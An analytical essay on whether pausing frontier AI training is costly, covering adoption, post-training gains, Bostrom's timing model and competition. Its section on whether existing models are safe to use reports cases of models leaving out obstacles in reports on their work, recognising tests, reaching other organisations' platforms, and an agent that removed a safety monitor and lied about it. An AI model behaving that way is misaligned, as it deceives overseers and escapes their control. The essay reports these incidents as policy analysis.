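The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put the opposite view to Amodei in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an interview from early 2026. "Diffusion is cope", he said, meaning that people blame slow adoption when a model can't do the job. He compared adopting AI with hiring people, which is slow and risky because the employer can't be sure whether an applicant is any good. Companies still hire all the time, and they pay their workers more than $50 trillion a year worldwide. An AI could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes, and once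 one copy had proved itself, the company could have as many more as it liked. Patel thinks that if models could do those workers' jobs, companies would find them easier to take on than new staff.

This argument is strong for AI that replaces a whole employee, but weaker for AI that speeds up part of a job, which is most of what the surveys measure. A company already has contracts, managers and security rules designed for human staff, so it can easily add another person, while its first AI agent may require changes to all three.

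Amodei replied that start-ups adopt Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, many months before large enterprises do, although it's the same product and easy to set up. Large companies have to put it through legal, security and compliance checks first. Both groups have access to the same model, so its capability can't explain the difference. But a delay of months is much shorter than the harvest argument requires. Amodei expects AI to spread "much faster than previous technologies have", and if he is right, companies could use up much of the undeployed value early in a long pause.

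The most direct evidence on Patel's side is how often models fail. The discount for failed tasks in Anthropic's revision removes between a third and nearly half of the original gain, and most of that loss is value that existing models can't deliver however widely people adopt them. Among businesses using the programming interface, success fell from about 60% on tasks that would take a person less than an hour to about 45% on those that would take five hours or more. In its November report, Anthropic also cited a randomised trial that found no time saved on complete software features. Patel made a related point about programming, where AI is supposed to have advanced most. People report starting many projects with tools like Claude Code, but he couldn't see a "renaissance of software" in the wider world.

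The two explanations are often hard to separate, even for one job. Medical secretaries use AI at a rate of 16.8%, compared with the 61% predicted from their tasks. The Equitable Growth column points to privacy rules and the consequences of errors in work with sensitive records. A better model would not change the privacy rules, but it might make errors rare enough for a clinic to accept.

Price may also limit how much value companies get from existing models, though the debate tends to leave it out. About a fifth of respondents to a McKinsey survey said that operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI. A pause might help these companies if developers used the chips freed from training to serve customers more cheaply.

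I think the second premise is partly true. Model capability alone can't explain such large differences between people doing the same work, but a model that fails on a third of its tasks also limits its users.

### Do new models raise usage and revenue?

The loss in the previous section's worked example depended heavily on whether better models make the yield from AI grow faster. Anthropic's revenue is the most obvious evidence that they do. Amodei told Patel that revenue grew from zero to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025, and that the company added another few billion in January 2026.

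Not all of this growth came from better models. Over the same years Anthropic released new products and hired salespeople, and its customers learned what the models were good for. A company can also grow by taking business from rivals. Ramp's *As AI adoption crosses 50%, the tokenmaxxing economy splits off and up* (2026) reports that the share of businesses paying Anthropic rose from 24.4% to 30.6% in March 2026, the largest monthly jump in Ramp's records. The share paying for any AI had taken a year to rise from 35% to 50.4%. Some of Anthropic's new customers were probably already paying OpenAI, and many businesses pay both.

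A good test would compare the same customers just before and just after a release, with prices unchanged. Ramp's figures for the summer of 2026 come closest, and they show little boost from the newest models. In *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, used daily records of businesses' token use (tokens are the small chunks of text by which developers charge) to track Fable, one of Anthropic's most capable models. He thinks the true adoption rate is even lower than his estimate, because the businesses in his sample are more technical than average. In *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026), he describes "mediocre adoption of Fable 5" and finds that cheaper, standard models such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Anthropic's Sonnet series account for the growth in volume. Some companies now set a standard model as the default for all staff because they find it good enough and less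 expensive.

Spending by the top 1% of firms, which provide the vast majority of AI companies' business revenue, fell by 9.7% in August, from $7,976 to $7,205 per employee. I wouldn't put much weight on one month, because many engineers take August off, the group is small, and Ramp had to revise its July figure upwards when late transactions came in. The average price businesses paid per million tokens also fell by 41% between March and September, from $1.15 to $0.68, so a customer would have had to use about 70% more tokens to keep its bill the same. Part of the price drop presumably reflects the move to cheaper models.

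Mikhailov's claim in PYMNTS that most business customers don't use the newest models fits this evidence, but frontier models may still be important to the customers who pay the most. In Ramp's data, Opus, Fable and OpenAI's Sol together account for 45% of tokens, down from a peak of 53% in August but higher than at the start of July. Frontier models cost more per token, so their share of spending must be higher than 45%. If revenue is even a rough guide to value, businesses get a large part of AI's value from models at or near the frontier.

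However, these frontier models would stay on sale during a pause, and companies could keep training cheaper ones below the frontier. If most of the next year's growth in use would have come from such cheaper models, much of it could still happen during a pause. The longer-run evidence is less favourable, since Anthropic could hardly have reached $10 billion in revenue by selling the models it had in 2023.

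## How far a trained model can be improved without a new frontier run

If pretraining had paused in 2023, Anthropic would still have been selling better models by 2025. Developers improve models in several ways after pretraining, and customers can make some improvements too. The worked example of the harvest argument left this out by fixing the potential of existing models at 100 for the whole pause. If that potential can keep rising, a pause sacrifices less than the example suggests. It also does less to hold capability still, which is most supporters' goal.

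### Five ways to improve a finished model

An insurer that wants a model to handle claims can fine-tune it on thousands of old claims and the decisions its staff made. Reinforcement learning requires only a way to score the model's own attempts, without past decisions to copy.

Other improvements change the model's weights little or not at all. Software around a model can send its arithmetic to a calculator, look up facts in a search engine, or store notes so the model can resume a long task. A developer can also use more computation on each answer, by having the model write out its reasoning or generating a hundred answers and using a second model to pick one. In distillation, a large model writes worked answers and developers train a smaller one to reproduce them, so customers get some of the large model's ability at a lower price.

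It is hard to compare a few extra points on a maths test with a few extra points on a programming test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted both into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Take a model trained with an amount of compute C and improve it. Then estimate C′, the compute that developers would need to train an unimproved model that performs equally well:

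compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

Suppose a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP scores 60% on a test, and 70% once it can use a search engine. If a model without the search engine would need 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to score 70%, the search engine gives the same gain as five times as much training compute.

One of the paper's real examples is Toolformer, a fairly small model that researchers taught to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. The extra training took about 0.1% of the original compute. Toolformer then beat GPT-3, which had about 20 times as much training compute, on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, so the gain on those tests was equivalent to increasing its training compute more than 20 times. On another set of questions, the largest model it beat had only about seven times its training compute.

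| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost per answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a cleaned collection of scientific text | about 5 on science tests, more than 67 on maths tests | about 10% | unchanged |
| Training on human examples and preferences (InstructGPT) | more than 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other language tests | about 0.3% | unchanged |
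| Tools (Toolformer) | more than 20 on some tests | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Software that lets copies of a model plan, remember and retry | more than 10 on a programming test | none | about 80 times higher |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers | more than 26 on a maths test | about 0.05% | about 200 times higher |
| Distillation from a larger model | about 10 on a range of tests | about 2.5% | unchanged |

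Davidson and colleagues took these results from other people's papers and have little confidence in any single figure. They often knew only that an improved model had beaten a larger one, so many of the figures are lower bounds. The gains are also narrower than those from more pretraining, which tends to help with almost everything. The InstructGPT row is the extreme case, with an enormous gain at following instructions and no gain on many other tests.

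Improvements can add to one another. When researchers combined the cleaned scientific text with a simple vote among many answers, the gain on two maths tests rose above 2,000. But a company pays for the extra answers every time a customer asks a question. As the first section showed, a pause might have let Anthropic serve at most about three times as much in early 2026. With that capacity, it could have used the method that costs 80 times more for only about 2.5% of its answers.

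The table also reports past gains. Tools, written-out reasoning and training on human preferences are now standard, so today's models already include most of these gains. Estimating how much more these methods can add requires newer evidence.

### GPT-5 and the years when pretraining stood still

Researchers found the most important new method around September 2024, when they learned to use far more reinforcement learning to train models that reason before answering. Until then, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pretraining as on post-training. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), the new techniques let developers cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a developer who would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could cut pretraining to $20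 million, keep post-training at $2 million, and get an equally good model.

The tenfold figure is a rough estimate that varies between tests. Compute for the largest training runs was growing about fivefold a year, so a tenfold gain equaled nearly a year and a half of that growth.

These techniques are how GPT-5 could outperform GPT-4.5 at tasks such as coding and search despite its probably smaller training run. GPT-4.5 had weakened the case for bigger pretraining runs. Most people found it disappointing, as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes.

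OpenAI did not apply the new methods to GPT-4.5, though doing so could have produced a still better model. Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time, the compute for experiments and the high-quality training tasks, and was under pressure from rivals to release something. A pause on pretraining would ease two of these constraints by giving developers more time and letting them move chips from preparing the next big run to post-training their largest existing models. The best model developed during a pause could therefore be much better than the best one on sale when the pause starts.

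Improvement through reasoning training can't continue at the same speed for long. Epoch AI cites an estimate that compute for reasoning training is growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training would go from 1% of pretraining compute to equal it in eight months, and after that each further increase would be as expensive as a new frontier run. Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) gives another reason to expect limits. In pretraining, a model gets a correction for every word or part of a word it predicts, while in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of words and learn only whether the final answer was right. Ord estimates that this cuts the information a model can learn per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

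OpenAI has since published better evidence of how far post-training carried its models. It comes from perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the i-th token that really came, and the text has N tokens, then:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

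Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity, and lower is better for both. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were tossing a coin between two tokens.

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, posted in November 2026, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki reported the loss of several models on the company's internal code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model about 0.76. If these figures use natural logarithms, the three models typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively. The recent model began to produce what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results in mathematics.

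In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's perplexity graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. If he is right, a ban on better pretraining that began just after GPT-4 could still have allowed a model close to GPT-5.2.

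The graph may be unreliable, because OpenAI seems to have changed how it splits text into tokens partway through and tested the models on only a small amount of text. Ord suspects that the graph's shape is an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz thinks that unlikely. Either way, post-training no longer accounts for nearly all the progress. OpenAI's pretraining began improving quickly again with GPT-5.3, and the mathematical breakthroughs came after one of those improvements. A pause now would therefore stop pretraining improvements that have recently contributed a lot, and the experience of 2023 to 2025 may overstate what developers could do without them.

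### A cheaper model that nearly matches the flagship

A model can also become more valuable by becoming cheaper, even if it is no more capable than the frontier. OpenAI's flagship GPT-6 Astra cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* announced a model that "nearly matches" Astra at programming, operating a computer and professional work, for $2 and $10.

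OpenAI's own test results mostly support this. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra tie on DeepSWE, which Mint's *GPT-6.1 Sol vs GPT-6 Astra* describes as a test of complex programming tasks in real codebases, and Sol costs about a fifth as much. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* reports that Sol came within 2.1 percentage points of Astra at operating a computer, for about a seventh of the cost per task. On a test of scientific work, Sol more than doubled the score of its predecessor, GPT-6 Sol, though Astra still led with 68.1%. Each task on that test cost $5.47 with Sol and $23.80 with Astra.

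In the next generation, GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a per cent of GPT-6.2 Astra on another programming test, again for about a fifth of the cost, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026).

We can't tell from these scores how OpenAI made Sol. It may have distilled Astra, trained the earlier Sol further, or started from a new base model. The method makes little difference to a pause on frontier training, because Astra already existed and a model that only approaches it isn't at the frontier. A company could keep releasing models like Sol, which would benefit the businesses that told McKinsey that operating costs limit their use of AI. But a crude limit on the compute of any new pretraining run might forbid Sol if OpenAI did start from a new base model.

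Distillation can improve a cheap model only until it matches the flagship, as Sol already has on DeepSWE. Prices could continue to fall during a long pause, but lower prices wouldn't help someone with a problem that Astra can't solve.

### The more a pause permits, the less it holds still

Anyone designing a pause must therefore choose between reducing the loss and keeping the models fixed for study. In the earlier worked example, the potential of the best models grows at 30% a year without a pause and not at all with one. If permitted post-training lets it grow at 15% a year during the pause, again compounding continuously, the total loss from a one-year pause falls from 1 to about 0.5, and the loss from a five-year pause falls from 154 to about 93. But after five years the permitted models could yield more than twice as much as those that existed when the pause began, so researchers who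 wanted that time to understand a fixed set of systems would have been studying changing ones. Banning post-training as well would keep the systems fixed but restore the full loss.

Limits on pretraining compute are among the more permissive kinds of pause. Epoch AI estimates that a developer limited to $20 million of pretraining could have matched a $200 million model once reasoning techniques arrived. Governments could try to allow for such gains in advance with the "safety buffer" that Davidson and colleagues recommend, taking precautions at a lower level of capability than currently looks dangerous. A government that expected a tenfold gain from later post-training would set its limit at a tenth of the compute it was worried about.

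A low limit on new pretraining runs would only restrict models that haven't been pretrained yet. It would not stop companies from improving the frontier base models they already own.

A limit on all the compute used to train a model, including post-training, becomes more effective as post-training grows. When post-training used 1% as much compute as pretraining, a developer could triple it and add only 2% to the total. Once the two are equal, tripling post-training doubles the total, which is much easier to notice. The limit still doesn't cover tools, surrounding software or extra computation per answer. Customers can add many of these themselves, and outsiders can also fine-tune open-weight models, sometimes for less than 0.01% of the cost of pretraining.

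Pachocki instead proposes that developers agree on a level of perplexity, combined with other measurements, that none of them will go below until they have reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to the current method of monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. Unlike a compute limit, this limit would also apply to a developer who used better methods to get a better base model from the same compute. The proposal doesn't specify which milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

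A perplexity limit allows about as much post-training as a limit on pretraining compute does. Pachocki himself lists this as a weakness, because written-out reasoning makes models drastically more capable without changing their perplexity. If Mowshowitz read the graph correctly, a limit slightly below GPT-4's perplexity would have restricted OpenAI very little for almost three years.

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) examines a simple version of such a limit, in which companies train no models with lower perplexity for at least a few months. All three write for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. One of their objections is that companies could cheat. A model that never writes the letter Z gives a probability of zero to every token containing one, so a single Z in the test text makes its perplexity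 infinite. The model could be extremely capable and still comply with any limit. An auditor would easily spot that trick, but might struggle with subtler ones, or with a company that had honest reasons to train its models to do something other than predict the next token.

They also think it plausible that post-training alone could turn today's base models into an AI that does AI research better than any human. That AI could then most likely build even smarter ones, whatever the limit on perplexity. In that case, a pause that permits unlimited post-training might give up little progress, but it might also fail to prevent what its supporters fear most.

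Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, because it would slow development and the industry could add limits on post-training later. They would like it much more if it also restricted the discovery of better pretraining methods that companies could save for when the limit ends. Letting post-training continue reduces that risk slightly, because the permitted models would be less far behind when the limit ends.

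The dilemma is less severe for some improvements than for others. Lower prices, familiarity with an insurer's claims and a connection to its database all add value without making the best model more capable in general. A rule could permit these and forbid any training meant to push a model past the current frontier. Reliability is harder to classify under such a rule. According to the previous section, models fail at about a third of the tasks people give them, so fixing those failures would add a lot of value. But a model that makes fewer mistakes can also work longer without supervision, which is a large part of what makes an agent more capable.

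### Whether existing models are safe enough to use

Some existing models may also be unusable for now. The harvest argument's third premise is that existing models are safe enough to deploy widely. But in late September 2026, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had already trained, because it wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company. Digital Trends adds that the model had become better at complex tasks but worse at respecting users' limits, and that OpenAI's tests also found problems with deception.

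OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later. According to InfoCity, it beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2% on one test of multistep professional work, at less than a third of the cost. If a pause beginning in September had stopped this model, customers doing that kind of work would mainly have lost the lower price.

It is less clear whether the replacement solved the safety problem. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's safety report, in which the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether they behave as intended, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. A manager who can't rely on an agent's report has to check the work, which uses up the time saved. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when someone was testing it, so its good test results are weaker evidence of how it behaves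 in ordinary use.

Incidents outside the test results support the same conclusion. Bloomberg reports that test versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models gained access to other organisations' online platforms. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI disclosed that an agent running on GPT-6 Astra, a model already on sale, had removed a safety monitor from some code and lied about it. These cases involved the companies' own agents, so they don't establish how often customers' agents behave this way. But a company deciding whether to let an agent work unsupervised has good reason to take them seriously.

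OpenAI briefly paused training of its most capable models and cut off their internet access before resuming. Cutting off access is a reasonable precaution during training, but an agent that orders parts from suppliers needs a connection to do its job.

GPT-6.1 Sol is a more encouraging case, because OpenAI made a model below the frontier much safer in one release. In a stress test of how safely models operate a computer, it failed 4.3% of the time, against 17.4% for GPT-6 Sol. It tried to get around warnings in 23.5% of cases, down from 64.4%. Stress tests are meant to provoke failures, so these rates are probably much higher than in normal work. Astra did better on both measures, at 2.4% and 17.4%, so companies that choose the cheaper model still accept somewhat more risk.

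Such repairs usually involve changing the weights, so a pause that forbids all post-training would stop developers from fixing the models that must be safe for the third premise to hold. Permitting repairs would require distinguishing them from training that makes a model more capable, but one reinforcement learning run can do both.

An agent with access to a company's systems can do far more damage than a chatbot that drafts letters for someone to read and correct. The larger estimates of the value still to be gained from existing models depend on each use of AI saving far more time than workers now report. Unsupervised agents are the most obvious way to save that much time, so the uses with the most value left to gain may also need the most safety work.

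## Benefits that existing models cannot supply

For office software, a pause is like closing a bridge when there is a slightly slower tunnel. If next year's model would draft contracts only a little better than this year's, a law firm loses little by keeping the old one. But if a future model would find a cure for a patient's untreatable disease and today's models can't, today's models are no substitute for her, even if many companies have yet to adopt them.

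Much faster economic growth would be just as hard to replace. Suppose advanced AI would make the economy grow by 30% a year instead of 3% (invented figures). A one-year delay would leave output about a fifth lower at every later date for as long as the boom lasted. The value still to be gained from deploying existing models wouldn't make up the difference, because it would arrive with or without a pause. Military advantage may have no substitute either, but most people who raise this objection are thinking of medicine.

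### The argument from medicine

*The costs of caution*, a 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, responds to a critic who asked what a moratorium would mean for people with terminal illnesses. About 150,000 people die every day, and sufficiently advanced medicine could prevent nearly all of those deaths. The world has tens of thousands of top biomedical researchers, and AI that could do everything they do would add the equivalent of hundreds of millions more. The author argues that anyone who thought we might cure cancer by 2200 should think there is a good chance of a cure within years of such AI arriving.

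One reader replied that a shortage of researchers often isn't the main constraint. Scientists designed the covid vaccine very quickly, and most of the delay came from trials, manufacturing and distribution. Another answered that if AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work people can) arrived in 2035, it could still bring the cure forward from 2200 to 2040. Those 160 years are the gain from building AGI at some point instead of never. A one-year pause would delay the cure from 2040 to 2041, and the harm would be the deaths and suffering of that extra year.

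Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He still thinks slowing down could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if it gave safety work an extra year or two. He adds that slowing down doesn't mean halting training. The forum post's writer also favoured slowing down, despite having grandparents in their nineties for whom faster AI might be the best hope of living more than a few more years.

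### Bostrom's calculation

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom, a philosopher who has long written about the risks of advanced AI, quantifies this trade-off. He compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. Waiting for a better surgeon makes sense only up to a point, because the patient may die of the condition first.

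He counts only the interests of people alive today. Without superintelligence, they have an average of 40 years left. If the launch goes well, new medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, and they live another 1,400 years on average. If it goes badly, everyone dies immediately. Launching now therefore gives people more expected years than never launching if

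(1 − P) × 1,400 > 40

where P is the probability of catastrophe. That holds for any P below 97%. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the cut-off would be 33%.

The 97% figure has little bearing on a pause, because a pause ends. Bostrom's second model asks how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year. If the launch comes after T years, when the risk has fallen to P(T), the expected number of remaining years is:

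40 × (1 − e^(−T/40)) + e^(−T/40) × (1 − P(T)) × 1,400

A person's expected years of life are the years they live before the launch, plus 1,400 years multiplied by the chance that they are alive to see it and the chance that it goes well. If the risk is 50% today and falls by a tenth of its value each year, an immediate launch gives 700 expected years. Waiting 9.4 years gives about 910, because the drop in risk to 19% outweighs the deaths of about a fifth of the population. Waiting 20 years gives only about 810, because the extra deaths outweigh the extra safety.

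The best delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* vary a great deal with both assumptions:

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

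The longest delays are justified when safety research moves at a moderate pace. Fast research soon leaves little risk to remove, while very slow research reduces risk too little to justify the deaths that occur during the delay.

Some of the answers also depend heavily on how people value the distant future. With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, the best choice is to launch immediately. If people discount future years of life by 3% a year, the best choice is to wait 29 years. If they also expect life after a successful launch to be twice as good, launching immediately is best again.

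Bostrom's model also makes short delays look too harmful, because it assumes everyone has the same chance of dying each year. It sets that chance at 2.5% to get an average of 40 remaining years, but real death rates are low for most people and rise steeply with age. His figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of the world's population, so a one-year delay causes less than a third as many deaths as it does in the model. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, using 0.75% instead of 2.5% lengthens the best delay from eight months to about eleven years. The true figure would be somewhat lower, since today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages, but it would still be far more than eight months.

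Bostrom also asks when a pause would do the most good. In a more detailed model, safety research speeds up once AGI exists, because researchers can then test the real system, and slows down again after a year or so. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 10% a year until then. The best pause begins when AGI is ready but before anyone deploys it widely, an approach Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It lasts 3.6 months if the risk is 20% today, 1.3 years if it is 50%, and three years if it is 80%.

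A pause on frontier training today would fall in the stage that Bostrom wants to move through quickly. However, in his detailed model a decision-maker can shorten the years before AGI but not lengthen them, so such a pause could never have come out as the best choice. The model also assumes that safety research makes only moderate progress before AGI exists. Amodei is more hopeful about the present stage. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from the weak models of the time, but he calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

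### How much of the benefit a delay destroys

If there is a 20% chance that the launch kills everyone, the cures that would follow a success count for only 80% of their value. Bostrom's formula includes this discount, but people who cite the daily death toll against a pause leave it out. A one-year pause would lead to the deaths of at most about 0.75% of the world's population, so it would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.75 percentage points. Much of the medical argument against a pause depends on whether a year of safety research would achieve that, which supporters and opponents can dispute.

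Counting future generations makes a delay much easier to justify, because a catastrophe would prevent them from ever existing, while a delay would harm them very little. Bostrom sets them aside in this paper, but notes his earlier finding that even very long delays can be worthwhile for them if the delays make extinction less likely. A launch would also expose everyone to risk without the consent that a surgical patient gives. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, gives his age as 58, fears that AI may kill him before he reaches 65, and calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent".

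Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, writes in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*, that if humanity waits until it can build AGI safely, "almost everyone will still get to reap the rewards". That is about right for a five-year pause, since 96% of people now alive would still be living at the end of it. The other 4%, more than 300 million people, would be disproportionately old and sick, and Bostrom points out that such people have the most to gain from an early launch. Bostrom also worries that a pause could become permanent by accident, which would destroy the benefit for everyone.

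### Tools instead of AGI

Aguirre also thinks that people could get nearly all of these benefits from what he calls Tool AI. He would prohibit systems that are highly autonomous, highly general and highly capable all at once. Developers could still build systems with one or two of those properties, such as a program that surpasses humans at predicting molecules but does nothing else. He argues that medicine already has scientists and needs better instruments for them more than it needs "a server farm full of a million digital geniuses". He concedes that curing all diseases would take longer this way and calls that "a real cost".

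If AI tools could provide many of AGI's benefits, a long pause would sacrifice much less. Bostrom considers an extreme case in which medicine reduces death rates to the level of healthy 20-year-olds before anyone launches AGI. If AGI is available immediately and launching it carries a 50% risk, the best pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.3. At 80% risk, it grows from 6.3 years to 18. He doubts that AI short of AGI would cut death rates quickly, because new treatments have to go through long trials and then reach patients around the world.

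Specialised tools can also be dangerous. A commenter on *The costs of caution* warned that a system as good with viral genomes as GPT-4 was with language could threaten civilisation. A pause on frontier training alone wouldn't stop anyone from building one.

### What recent discoveries show

The best evidence for specialised systems comes from biology. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to David Baker, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for protein design and structure prediction (Manyika 2026, *Introductory Notes*). Hassabis and Jumper's system, AlphaFold, predicts the shapes of proteins, which helps researchers look for drugs. Developers could train more such systems during a pause.

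Most of this year's striking results are in mathematics and come from general-purpose models. Meta says its released model Muse Spark helped mathematicians write six papers that solve five open problems. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026), the mathematicians used an ordinary chat window. Anyone could have done the same with a model already on the market, so these results show value in existing models that people had not yet used.

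On 1 August, OpenAI announced that its model Astra had solved or made substantial progress on ten problems that had been open for at least a decade. Astra was still awaiting public release at the time (Quartz, 2026), but OpenAI was selling it by early September. OpenAI said each result cost less than $2,000, but the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) noted that it didn't say how often it had spent that much and failed.

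The most famous result came from a model that OpenAI withheld. In September the company announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery* reports that the work took about 10,000 agents and millions of dollars of computing. OpenAI described the model as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". Shortly before, two mathematicians claimed a related result about frictionless fluids, after a year of slow work that sped up when they used several AI models. One of the mathematicians works at Anthropic, so some of those models may not have been public.

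In October, OpenAI published 722 more manuscripts from the same withheld model, which had attempted about 4,000 problems. Computing power was not the main factor this time. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, and nearly every result came from a single agent given a single prompt. The better model therefore probably made the difference, although a fair test would give Astra the same 4,000 problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* cautions that many of the claims still need checking.

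These results support the objection to the extent that recent frontier training made them possible. Mathematicians told NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that AI had suddenly arrived in their field within the past six months. A pause that began in 2025 would probably have prevented most of these discoveries, even if people had made full use of the models available then. A pause that begins now would not prevent any of them, because the withheld model already exists, though nobody knows what the next models would add.

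Even in mathematics, people are slow to use what AI produces. Experts interviewed by NPR believe the Navier–Stokes proof is correct, but one said the paper "doesn't teach us much" as it stands. The hoped-for benefits, such as better models of turbulence, depend on someone understanding why the equations break down. Mathematicians could spend much of a pause working through the proofs they already have.

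Drugs take longer to check than many proofs, because software can check those proofs but a drug has to go through trials on patients. If existing systems already suggest more promising drugs than hospitals can test, a short pause might not delay any cures. But if most candidates fail because nobody understands the disease well enough, testing more candidates of the same quality won't help much, and a better model might.

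## What standing still costs when rivals do not stop

The losses described so far would fall on everyone who might have used the missing models. A company or government that pauses alone also falls behind its rivals. If Anthropic stopped training for a year while OpenAI and Google carried on, Anthropic might never recover, though most people would barely notice because they could buy a better model from one of the other two.

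Pausing causes an absolute loss to society, because AI is less capable than it would have been, and a relative loss to any party that falls behind its rivals. The harvest argument is about the absolute loss. Good existing models can keep that loss small, but they do much less for a party whose competitors have better ones.

### A joint pause and a lone pause

Suppose two companies, A and B, share a market worth $100 billion a year if next year's models are on sale and $96 billion if only this year's are. These figures are invented, though the 4% gap is about what a one-year pause cost in the earlier worked example. Training the next model costs $5 billion. Companies with equally good models split the market evenly, and a company with the only new model takes 70% of it. After training costs, the companies would earn, in billions of dollars:

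| | B trains | B pauses |
|---|---|---|
| **A trains** | A 45, B 45 | A 65, B 30 |
| **A pauses** | A 30, B 65 | A 48, B 48 |

If both companies pause, each earns $3 billion more than if both train, because it saves $5 billion on training and loses only $2 billion in sales. But A earns $15 billion more by training than by pausing if B trains, and $17 billion more if B pauses. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each company does better by training whatever the other does, so they end up with $45 billion each when they could have had $48 billion.

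The quality of existing models mainly affects the joint pause. If they were such poor substitutes for new ones that the market shrank to $70 billion, a joint pause would leave each company with $35 billion, $10 billion less than if both trained. But the $30 billion that A earns by pausing alone depends on how many customers stay with A when B has a better model. A would have to keep at least 45% of the market for a lone pause to pay for itself.

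Good existing models may also help A a little, because a customer who is satisfied with this year's model has less reason to leave, especially if A cuts its price. But where customers can easily change supplier, a small difference in quality can shift a large share of the market.

### How long a lead lasts

Amodei estimates that the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another and that their lead over China seldom exceeds six to 12 months, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If a rival keeps moving at the same speed, a six-week pause uses up about half of a three-month lead. A year-long pause by every American company would use up the whole American lead over China, even if that lead were 12 months.

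This arithmetic could be too pessimistic, because followers can copy methods that leaders have already found, but they lose that advantage once they catch up. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, particularly if the question is whether China would push the frontier much further by itself.

It could also be too optimistic, because AI does a growing share of AI research. OpenAI says its agents do about three days of work for every day its human researchers work, according to Rodriguez. If a rival automated all of its research, she argues, it could make several months' progress during a one-month pause. METR, which recently examined Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If rivals have sped up as much, a developer that pauses now would fall about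 twice as far behind as it would have in a pause of the same length a year ago.

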